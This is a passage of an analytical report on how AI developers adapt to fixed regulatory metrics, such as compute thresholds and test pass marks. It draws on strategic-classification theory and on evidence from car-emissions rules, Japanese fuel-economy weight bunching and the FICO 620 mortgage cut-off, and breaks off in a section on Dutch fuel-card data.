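# How AI developers adapt to fixed evaluation metrics over repeated rounds of regulation

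## Regulators, developers and the metrics between them

Regulators who want a product to be safe or clean usually cannot observe that quality directly, so they base their rules on a metric, a number that stands in for it. For a car, the metric may be the carbon dioxide it emits in a laboratory test. For an AI model, it may be the amount of computation used to train it. Once a rule depends on a metric, firms adjust to it, the regulator sees the results and keeps or changes the rule, and the firms adjust again. Each of these cycles is a round. This report is about how AI developers adapt over many rounds.

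A developer can raise its score on a metric through improvement, which raises the quality the metric is meant to measure, or through gaming, which leaves that quality unchanged and may or may not be legal. Two mathematical theories describe the repeated interaction between regulators and developers. Strategic classification is the theory of choosing a decision rule when the people or firms subject to it can spend money or effort to change their measured features. Performative prediction is the theory of predictive models whose deployment changes the data later used to evaluate them. Few AI rules have gone through several rounds yet, so most of the evidence comes from older rules in other industries and from unofficial contests in which AI developers compare their models.

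### Goodhart's law

The best-known source of the idea that targets spoil measures is monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust would explain some of that. But *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart's own account, reports that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. The governor of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

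Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark, with a little evidence behind it and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

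The two versions differ in a way that matters for regulation. Goodhart's concerns the relationship between two quantities. A laboratory can keep measuring a car's emissions accurately even when those readings no longer predict its emissions on the road, and a more precise instrument will not fix this. Goodhart also noted that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation they have noticed so that they can claim success.

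Goodhart helped to formalize his law nearly half a century after he stated it as a joke. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated historical data, publishes it, and applies it to newcomers who can shift their recorded features at a cost. Suppose that shifting a feature by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, and that the feature has weight β in the rule. A newcomer then shifts it by β/*c*, because any further shift would cost more than it adds to the prediction. This makes the prediction too high by β²/*c*. With a weight of 2 and a *c* of 4, the shift is 0.5 and the error is 1. Doubling the weight quadruples the error. The error is therefore largest when a rule puts a heavy weight on a feature with a low cost of shifting.

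A published rule can change what it measures even when nobody games it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest road after a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road clogs and the prediction fails, though nobody tried to deceive anyone. For this reason, they do not treat performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. Regulators also have reason to keep the distinction, because a metric can stop measuring what it was meant to measure even if every firm in the industry is honest.

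### From classifiers to regulators

The basic game of strategic classification comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper opens with the example of a school that has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school starts counting books in admissions, parents can buy many books and leave them unread.

In the formal version, a player named Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting a second player, Contestant, based on his features. Contestant studies the rule and may alter his features, at a cost both players know, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1. So if the rule would reject his original features, he finds the lowest-cost change that would get him accepted and makes it if it costs less than 2. This is his best response, the action that serves him best given what the other player has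 done. Jury is called the leader because it commits first, and Contestant is the follower. Jury wants a rule whose verdicts on the altered features match the true labels of the original ones as often as possible.

The roles carry over to regulation fairly directly. The right-hand column gives the European Union's rule on carbon dioxide from new cars, for comparison.

| In the theory | In AI regulation | In the EU rule on car emissions |
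|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | The regulator | EU legislators and the European Commission |
| Agents | AI developers | Carmakers |
| Features | Measured results, such as test scores or training compute | Grams of CO₂ per kilometre in an official test |
| Hidden label | Whether the model is in fact safe | CO₂ emitted on the road |
| Cost | The money, time or lost capability it takes to change a result | Engineering work and dearer cars |

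The hidden label fits AI regulation poorly. In the game, Jury either knows the true labels or can ask for a sample of them. A lender can get something similar by waiting to see who defaults. An AI regulator cannot get a comparable sample of models marked safe and unsafe, especially for catastrophic failures, which will be rare if the rules work. The game also treats the label as fixed, so every change Contestant makes counts as gaming. But developers can respond to a safety test by making a safer model, and the theory must be extended to count that as an improvement.

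Performative prediction is less specific about motives. It replaces the individual agents with a function, the distribution map, which gives the data that the whole population will produce under each possible rule. It does not specify how people get from the rule to the data, so it is useful when a regulator can watch an industry respond but does not know any firm's costs.

### A few large firms

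Both theories fit best where there are many small agents. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard version of strategic classification assumes all individuals strategize in the same way, so one representative agent can stand for all of them. That agent responds to the current rule and does not think about the next one. This is a sensible assumption for one borrower among millions, because nothing she does will alter next year's scoring formula. It is a poor description of frontier AI, where a handful of companies train the most capable models. Each company knows that it supplies a large part of the evidence a regulator will use to write the next rule.

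*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a rule-setter who learns over many rounds from one long-lived agent. The agent may accept a worse result today to mislead the learner and do better later. The paper's remedy is for the learner to wait *D* rounds before acting on what it sees. If the agent values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, it will then sacrifice at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) of its present payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The delay needed depends on how patient the agent is. Five rounds lower the bound to about 0.06 for an impatient agent with γ = 0.5, but it takes about fifty rounds to reach 0.05 for a patient one with γ = 0.9. Large AI companies plan for the long run, and a regulator that revises its rules every year or two cannot wait fifty rounds.

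Size also helps a group that coordinates its data to steer the rule a learner fits to it. In a theorem reviewed by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the group attaches an unusual signal to its data, together with the outcome it wants the learner to associate with that signal. If the group makes up a share α of the population, and the signal occurs naturally with frequency ξ, the plan succeeds with probability at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α. If the signal occurs naturally one time in a hundred, a group with a fifth of the data succeeds at least 96 per cent of the time, while the formula guarantees nothing for a group with a thousandth. The theorem assumes a learner that fits its rule mechanically, whereas regulators deliberate, so it gives only some idea of how much influence a group would gain by supplying a fifth of a regulator's evidence.

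Large firms can also change a rule in ways that neither theory includes. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting carmakers meet their 2025–2027 emission targets on a three-year average instead of year by year, and Parliament and Council adopted the change that June. A December package to support the sector included a proposal to lower the 2035 target for reducing tailpipe emissions from 100 per cent to 90 per cent. Whatever part lobbying played, the rule-makers plainly considered the industry's condition as well as its emissions data, which individual borrowers cannot expect a credit bureau to do for them.

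Theorists have also begun to account for how developers react to one another as well as to the regulator. If one developer tunes its model to a public test, its rivals look worse until they do the same. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting one agent's manipulation affect the others, and shows that under certain assumptions the agents' responses still settle into a single predictable equilibrium.

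*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) describes both theories as essentially one-shot and instead models one regulator and one firm interacting over many reporting cycles. That description is a little unfair to performative prediction, whose central results concern a rule that is repeatedly refitted. But as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the population in the basic model reacts to each rule as if it were the first one deployed. By contrast, a company that has hired a team to prepare its models for one official test will still have that team for the next one, so responding will cost it less.

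### Which AI rules rest on a number

Several of the most important AI rules contain a number, nearly always an amount of training compute, counted in floating-point operations (the single arithmetic steps that a computer carries out). This number usually determines which developers a law covers. Whether their models are safe enough is then a matter of judgement.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider may argue that a model above this threshold is harmless, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. No test score is enough to meet these duties. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published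 in July 2025, explains the duties in more detail. It is voluntary, and signatories to its safety chapter define their own tiers of risk and explain why they regard the remaining risk as acceptable. The Act separately classifies some AI systems as "high-risk" based on their purpose, with no compute threshold. Under a recent amendment, the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

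The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the duties may apply even to developers who keep a model in-house. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), so the European loop is a few months into its first enforced round. The unit that would evaluate models has 36 staff (Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a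 36-person team*), which suggests that it will rely for some time on developers' own measurements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. It also centres on published safety plans and prompt incident reports, and neither law requires a model to pass a specified test.

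The federal arrangement is harder to classify. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders do not know whether any score counts as a pass.

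*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, claims that AI oversight is largely built on measurement. This is a fair description of how developers and evaluators work, since test results fill the safety documents that officials read, but the law attaches few consequences to any particular result. The one metric with direct legal force is the amount of compute used in training, which is an input to the product. Legislators chose it because larger training runs had so far tended to produce more capable models. Using that correlation to regulate developers puts it under pressure, and how they behave around the threshold is a separate question. Test scores matter less directly, as evidence that developers often select and officials then weigh.

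### Cars, credit and benchmarks

Vehicle testing has the longest record of a regulator and a few large firms adapting to each other. For decades the EU tested new cars on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a gentle laboratory run on rollers that lasted about twenty minutes. Its urban part dates from 1970. In September 2017 the EU began introducing the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), also a laboratory test, but longer, faster and based on records of real driving. The United States has its own laboratory cycles. Carmakers run most of the tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeats a sample.

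According to the European Commission, a manufacturer whose fleet exceeds its carbon dioxide target must pay €95 per gram per kilometre of excess for each new car it registered that year. An excess of two grams per kilometre across a million cars would cost €190 million. As in AI, a small number of powerful firms know more about the technology than the regulator and take part in the testing. The main difference is that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity with a settled unit, and the regulator can find out later what the test missed. New EU cars have carried on-board fuel monitors for this purpose since 2021, but no instrument does the same for the safety of an AI model.

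Credit scores fit the theorists' models much more closely. A score such as the American FICO, which runs from 300 to 850, predicts from a person's borrowing record whether they will repay, and lenders use it to grant loans and set interest rates. FICO publishes the broad ingredients of the score but keeps the formula secret, and Hardt and colleagues observe that fear of gaming is a common argument for such secrecy. Scoring firms refit their models as behaviour changes, which makes credit a natural place to study repeated rounds. But the agents are millions of individuals with no say over the next formula, and lenders learn within a few years who has defaulted. Findings from credit scoring therefore need some care when applied to five or ten AI companies, whose failures may not leave a similar record.

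Finally, benchmarks involve the firms and products this report is about. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that anyone can use to score and compare AI models. Developers announce the scores when they release a model, and customers and investors read them. Researchers write a harder set when the old one no longer distinguishes between models, so a round can take a year or less. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also affect the scores. OpenAI disclosed some contamination in its report on GPT-4, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

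Benchmarks have no regulator. The people who publish them cannot demand documents or impose fines, and a poor score reduces a developer's sales and prestige but never affects its permission to operate. It is unclear which way this biases the comparison with regulation, because legal penalties would give developers a stronger reason to reach the required number, while audits would encourage them to do so honestly.

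## How a developer responds to one fixed threshold

Suppose a regulator publishes a single pass mark and doesn't change it. As in Hardt and colleagues' game, a developer below the mark raises its score only if passing is worth more than the increase costs. It stops at the mark because further points cost money and bring no benefit.

Suppose the threshold is 70, passing is worth 10 units of effort to every developer, and raising a score by one point takes 2 units. No developer will then raise its score by more than five points. A developer whose true score is 68 (the score it would get if it made no effort to reach the threshold) uses 4 units and has a net gain of 6. A developer at 64 would need 12 units to gain 10, so it accepts failure. A developer at exactly 65 breaks even. If we assume it makes the effort, every developer with a true score of 65 or higher passes.

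A regulator who wants to pass only developers with true scores of at least 70 must therefore set the threshold at 75. A developer at 69 would need six more points, which would cost more than passing is worth, so the test sorts everyone correctly. But a developer with a true score of 70 has to spend 10 to pass, and one at 73 has to spend 4, because they would fail if they reported their true scores, even though both are good enough.

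The algorithm in Hardt and colleagues' paper finds this shift from data. It takes a sample of cases whose true labels are known, works out which of them developers would raise to each candidate mark, and returns the mark that would produce the fewest errors. The shift of five points comes from dividing the value of passing by the cost of a point, so the regulator has to know both. If a point costs 1 instead of 2, developers will add up to ten points, and a true score of 65 is enough to pass a mark of 75. If a point costs 4, the same mark fails everyone whose true score is below 72.5.

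Rules that combine several measurements can be much harder to set. The algorithm works when each combination of results has its own cost and moving from one to another costs the difference. For more general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be hard even to find a rule that cannot be improved by changing any single verdict. These results describe worst cases, which a regulator might face when combining a dozen safety tests but not when using one score and one pass mark.

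### What a stricter mark costs honest developers

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "social burden" for the expense that falls on developers between 70 and 75. A rule's social burden is the average cost of passing for those who deserve to pass, including any who would rather fail than bear that cost. The table shows the social burden for four possible pass marks, assuming that the true scores of qualified developers are spread evenly from 70 to 100.

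| Pass mark | True scores that pass | Errors | Cost to a developer at 70 | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 and up | Admits 65 to 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 | 67 and up | Admits 67 to 70 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 75 | 70 and up | None | 10 | 0.83 |
| 78 | 73 and up | Rejects 70 to 73 | 16 | 2.13 |

As the mark rises, accuracy improves up to 75 and then gets worse, while the burden keeps growing. Milli and colleagues proved a general version of this tradeoff. If looking like a better case always takes more effort and looking like a worse one takes none, any rule that is more accurate than the naive one (here, a mark of 70) also places a higher burden on the people it ought to accept. No regulator has a reason to go above 75, but every mark from 70 to 75 is a defensible compromise, and the best one depends on how much harm an unqualified developer would do. For a test meant to prevent catastrophes,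 the regulator would presumably want a mark near 75.

Milli and colleagues also suggest starting near the naive mark and raising it gradually, because people take time to learn how to beat a new rule. Their example is self-published romance novelists who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations. This advice suits a large population better than it suits frontier AI, where a company with a dedicated evaluation team could find the best response before the first test.

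The burden also falls unevenly. If one group pays κ times as much per point as another and the two are otherwise alike, its burden is κ times as large, and the gap between them widens whenever the mark goes up. Suppose that small AI developers pay 6 per point and large ones pay 2. At a mark of 75, the burden is 2.5 for small developers and 0.83 for large ones. Small developers can also afford fewer than two points each, so one with a true score of 72 fails, while a large developer with the same score pays 6 and passes. The theorem does not establish whether small developers pay more per point, but it seems likely, since the cost of a team that prepares models for tests does not shrink in proportion to the company.

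Milli and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 real American credit scores to examine who would bear the burden of a stricter cut-off. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising a lender's cut-off therefore increased the cost of qualifying more for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white borrowers, whatever cost per point the researchers assumed. Because these costs are hypothetical, the results don't measure what anyone paid.

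### Bunching in the Japanese car market

The game predicts that, with the mark at 70, every developer whose true score is between 65 and 70 will get a measured score of exactly 70. If a hundred developers have true scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, about ten of them will score exactly 70, leaving the range just below it empty. Economists call this pattern bunching, and outsiders can check for it without knowing anyone's true score.

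Bunching at a threshold shows that developers respond to it, but it does not show that they are cheating. When the threshold is 75, the developers who bunch there all deserved to pass. Bunching also does not show whether they reached 75 by gaming the metric or by improving.

Japan's fuel-economy rules provide an unusually clean test. They demand less of heavier cars, and the requirement falls in steps. Under the schedule that applied until 2008, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre once a car weighed 1,520 kg. By adding 20 kg to a model of 1,500 kg, a carmaker could earn a much easier target for it. (Each company had to meet the average of its cars' targets, weighted by sales, so an easier target for one model helped the whole fleet.)

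Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the weights of all new car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The data covered about 1,100 to 1,700 configurations a year, with weights recorded in steps of 10 kg. To estimate how many models there would have been at each weight without the rule, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the weights at the thresholds. Because the extra models at a threshold must have come from other weights, Ito and Sallee then raised the curve below each threshold until its total matched the actual number of models.

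Ito and Sallee found 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kg as the curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. Overall, carmakers had made about 10 per cent of vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kg on average. They assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step, so the true increase may be larger.

In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with thresholds at different weights, and the spikes moved to those weights. This move is hard to explain by anything except the rules, and a preference among engineers or customers for certain weights would not account for it. However, a subsidy with the same thresholds began that year and probably contributed to the later spikes.

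The response worked against the purpose of the policy, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee's back-of-the-envelope estimate puts the cost of the additional deaths at about $1 billion a year. The steps had a rationale, since a single target for all cars would have been far more expensive for makers of large ones. Ito and Sallee's simulations suggest that a uniform target would have cost less overall only if companies could trade credits.

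This is the evidence on fixed thresholds most relevant to AI. The firms are few and sophisticated, and they can control the measured quantity precisely. Weight also has the same role in the Japanese rule as training compute has in AI law, because the regulator uses it only to decide how much to demand.

### The jump at a credit score of 620

American mortgage lending has a well-known threshold at a FICO credit score of 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) studied more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had securitized, meaning bundled together and sold to investors. The number of loans with little or no proof of the borrower's income jumped at 620 by about 110 per cent on average, which looks at first like another case of bunching.

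Lenders had changed their behaviour, but borrowers had not pushed their scores up to 620. Scores in the general population show no jump at that point, and raising one takes three to six months. Loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer than loans just below, but they were more likely to default within two years. The difference was 10 to 25 per cent of the average default rate, which was about 5 per cent. Keys and colleagues concluded that investors were more willing to buy loans above 620, and that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

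Keys and colleagues supported this with two comparisons. Where borrowers had fully documented their income, the number of loans jumped at 600 instead, but defaults did not, presumably because the documents left less for a careful lender to discover. When New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending, which they believed had made loans harder to sell, the jump at 620 shrank. After the states relaxed the laws, it returned sooner than borrowers could have adjusted their scores.

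Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer a different explanation. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought many American mortgages, told lenders to examine applicants with credit scores below 620 more carefully. They also built the cut-off into the software that most lenders used to assess applications. Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders checked applicants above 620 less carefully because they were following these guidelines, whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

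A simple model shows why such a guideline could make sense. Suppose that a close investigation costs 1 per cent of the loan and catches half of those who would default. It pays for itself only if the chance of default is above 2 per cent, so the lender should investigate only borrowers above that cut-off. About 2 per cent of loans go bad just on the safe side of the cut-off, but only about 1 per cent do just on the risky side, because the lender weeds out half of the bad borrowers there. The default rate therefore jumps at the cut-off even though the lender is behaving sensibly and has no plans to sell the loans.

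The two theories differ on whether the share of loans that lenders sold should jump at 620. It should if easier sales caused the lax checking. Keys and colleagues could not test this in their main dataset, which contained only securitized loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the lenders had kept. They found jumps at 620 in the number of loans and in defaults, but none in the share sold. They also point out that the state laws restricted risky lending directly and so would have affected defaults under either theory.

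Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one supplying the government-sponsored companies and the other private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 per cent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) included loans that banks had kept and still found an effect for poorly documented subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman's explanation fits the jump at 620 better, in part because it also accounts for a similar jump at 660, but the broader dispute about securitization continues.

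Both sides blame the lenders, which matters more for the theory of thresholds. The basic game has a rule-maker and a party that wants to pass, with nobody in between. At 620, the applicants did not move across the threshold, but the lenders checked them less carefully on one side of it. Something similar could happen in AI if evaluators, or a company's own safety staff, came to treat a model just below a legal threshold as needing little examination.

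### Staying below a compute threshold

Compute thresholds reverse the incentive, since a developer avoids duties by staying below the line. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut it by a tenth and avoid the European presumption of systemic risk, probably with little loss of capability, whereas a company planning a run of 10²⁶ would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute. The theory therefore predicts that developers who would otherwise have slightly exceeded 10²⁵ will bunch just below it, and that those whose plans far exceed it will not respond.

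Developers can legally stay below a training-compute threshold in several ways, at least in principle. The simplest is to stop training early. A developer can also use better algorithms or cleaner data to get the same capability from fewer operations. Since the thresholds count only training compute, it can use less compute in training and let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. It can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or start from a model that another company has trained, but whether these two methods work depends on whose operations the rule counts and how far back it counts them. California also has a revenue threshold, which developers can stay under however much compute they use.

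These methods affect safety differently. Stopping early produces a weaker model, so the law has arguably done some good. The other methods can produce a model as capable as one above the threshold, in which case compute is no longer a good proxy for what legislators wanted to measure. Developers also have good commercial reasons to train efficiently, so an efficient model just below the threshold is not in itself evidence of avoidance.

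Nobody appears to have published evidence of bunching below a compute threshold. Evidence from other industries with size limits is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite research that found American livestock farms staying small to qualify for milder federal rules, and suggestive evidence that some companies shrank to avoid the securities regulations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But they also cite a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms in polluted counties. Firms responded by locating in counties the rules did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they changed their size.

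The response may also be weaker in Europe than it was in the Japanese car market. The European threshold only creates a presumption, so crossing it changes a developer's position less abruptly than an extra 20 kg changed a carmaker's. And enforcement began so recently that developers planned most existing models before they had much to fear from it.

A proper test would require precise figures for the training compute of models on both sides of the threshold. An outside estimate accurate only to within a factor of two cannot distinguish a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations from one of 1.8 × 10²⁵. Developers' own records could, but the AI Office would also need them for models below the threshold. Records of the compute a company budgeted before a run would be especially useful, because they would show cuts that can't be seen from the final figure alone.

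Even perfect records might not settle the matter soon, because there are so few large models. At one threshold in the Japanese data with few cars near it, Ito and Sallee estimated an excess of about five cars with a standard error of about six, which is indistinguishable from zero. A handful of AI models just under 10²⁵ would be equally hard to interpret.

The best evidence would come from a change in the rules. If models gathered below 10²⁵, then gathered below a new threshold after legislators raised it, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, as it was in Japan. Until then, researchers could check whether the gap below 10²⁵ differs from the gap below California's 10²⁶, and whether models just under either threshold use unusually large amounts of compute to answer questions.

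### When a weak requirement lowers safety

So far each developer has acted alone, but AI products often pass through more than one company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. The first company brings the product up to some level of safety, the specialist can add more, and they share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the general-purpose model, the specialist's finished product, or both.

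In the paper's main example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, and with revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. If the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its unregulated level, the general-purpose company knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall or leave the market. If the equal split stays in place, the general-purpose company can invest nothing. The specialist still makes a tiny profit by doing all the work itself, and it stops at 0.49.

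Safety falls slightly, while the general-purpose company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245 and the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to 0.005. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect if the split stays equal, and the product's safety ends up exactly at the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce the product's safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the general-purpose company does better by ignoring the minimum and investing as before.

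Laufer and colleagues proved that however the two companies divide the revenue, some weak minimum backfires in this way as long as both get a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the general-purpose company takes more of the revenue. The proof assumes costs of this squared form, a single measure of safety and a requirement that applies only to the specialist. In simulations, the effect also appeared when the companies chose performance and safety together. A minimum cannot backfire if it is at or above the safety level the companies would have reached without it.

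This result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they paid only for performance, neither company would invest in safety unless required to, and any minimum that the specialist could afford to meet would raise safety. The danger that a minimum will reduce safety is therefore greatest for faults that buyers notice, such as errors by a medical tool, and smaller for risks that fall mainly on other people, which compute thresholds are meant to address.

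A requirement on both companies works much better in the model. With a minimum of 0.5 for the general-purpose company and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have gained from investing more without the rule, but neither could rely on the other to do so. The rule makes their commitments credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

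The EU AI Act will place duties on both model developers and the companies that build products with their models, but a developer that trains a general-purpose model with just under 10²⁵ operations normally doesn't have to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that builds the model into a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, will have to meet the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. If those rules require less safety than customers already demand, the developer will have a reason to leave safety work to the companies that buy its model.

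## When a higher score means a better system

The examples of pass marks so far have assumed that a point takes the same effort to earn whether the developer improves the system or games the metric. In practice the two take different amounts of effort, and a developer that wants to pass with as little effort as possible will usually combine them.

Suppose a developer's score is *e* + *g*, where *e* is the amount of real improvement and *g* is the amount of gaming. Improvement costs *e*²/2 and gaming costs *g*²/8. Each additional unit of either costs more than the last, but any given amount of gaming costs a quarter as much as the same amount of improvement. A developer that needs 5 points could earn them all through real improvement at a cost of 12.5. It minimizes its total cost by dividing the work so that a small additional gain in score costs the same either way. That gain costs *e* per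 point through improvement and *g*/4 per point through gaming, so *g* must be four times *e*. The developer therefore does one unit of improvement and four of gaming, at a total cost of 2.5, and only a fifth of the gain in its score is real.

The split changes as gaming gets dearer:

| Cost of gaming | Improvement | Gaming | Real share of the gain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g*²/8 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 2.5 |
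| *g*²/4 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 33% | 4.17 |
| *g*²/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 6.25 |
| 2*g*² | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10 |
| Gaming impossible | 5 | 0 | 100% | 12.5 |

With costs of this form, the real share depends only on the relative costs of improvement and gaming. If the regulator raises the requirement from 5 to 10, the developer doubles both, and real improvement rises from 1 to 2. A tougher target therefore helps, but it is expensive. To get 5 units of real improvement, the regulator would have to demand 25 points, and the developer would spend 12.5 on improvement and 50 on gaming. If gaming cost 2*g*² instead, a requirement of 6.25 points would produce the same improvement, with about 3 spent on gaming.

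How much of a gain is real also depends on how many models the developer has. A trick that works on one model often works on the next with no extra work, whereas each model may need its own improvement. If the developer in the first row has two models to get through the test and can use the same trick on both, the share of each model's gain that comes from real improvement falls from a fifth to a ninth.

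### What a scoring rule can reward

The example leaves out work that no test measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a founding paper of the economics of incentives. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws time and effort away from the rest. Their example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test results and so neglects to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage with no bonus.

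This loss can happen without gaming. A company could move its best safety researchers onto a compulsory test for biological-weapons risks, earn every point honestly, and have nobody left to look for dangers that the test's designers had not thought of. The argument depends on people being willing to do a fair amount of the unmeasured work without a bonus, and on the tasks competing for their time. If work on the test also uncovers other faults, the incentive helps with both the measured and the unmeasured work.

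In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked which kinds of effort a scoring rule can bring about. Suppose that an hour of real safety work adds one point to each of two tests, while an hour of gaming adds 1.5 points to one test and nothing to the other. If the regulator uses only the test that gaming raises, gaming adds more points per hour. If the regulator adds the two scores together, real work adds 2 points an hour and gaming adds only 1.5, so the developer does real work.

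Now suppose an hour of gaming adds 3 points. Twenty minutes of gaming on each test then achieves as much as an hour of real work, so no weighting of the two scores can make honest work the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that a regulator can induce a kind of effort only if no mix of other activities would raise every measured feature by at least as much with less total effort. They also showed that if any scoring rule can induce it, a weighted sum can too. If no weighted sum works, the regulator therefore needs a new measurement, because a more complex formula for combining the old ones won't help.

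The regulator also has to know which measured features cause the quality it wants. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, defines a change in a feature as improvement if it causes the true outcome to change, and as gaming if it does not. In the example of the school that counts the books in applicants' homes, the rule encourages parents to do something useful if having books helps children learn. If the children learn more because educated parents, who buy more books, also help with homework, the rule only encourages parents to buy books. Records of books and grades may look the same in both cases.

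Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that any general method for finding rules that reward improvement could also be used to work out which variables cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as a causal inference problem, and more of the same data may not solve it. Suppose a regulator notices that AI companies with big teams of adversarial testers have fewer serious incidents. It cannot tell from this whether requiring bigger teams would prevent incidents, because companies that are already careful may also hire more testers. To find out, it would need an experiment or something close to one.

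### Fuel purchases and laboratory tests

To find out how much of a gain was real, a researcher needs a second measurement that the firms had no reason to game. For cars, fuel purchases provide one. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used records from a Dutch company that provides fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. Drivers entered their car's mileage at the pump each time they filled up. After removing unreliable entries, they had data on 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

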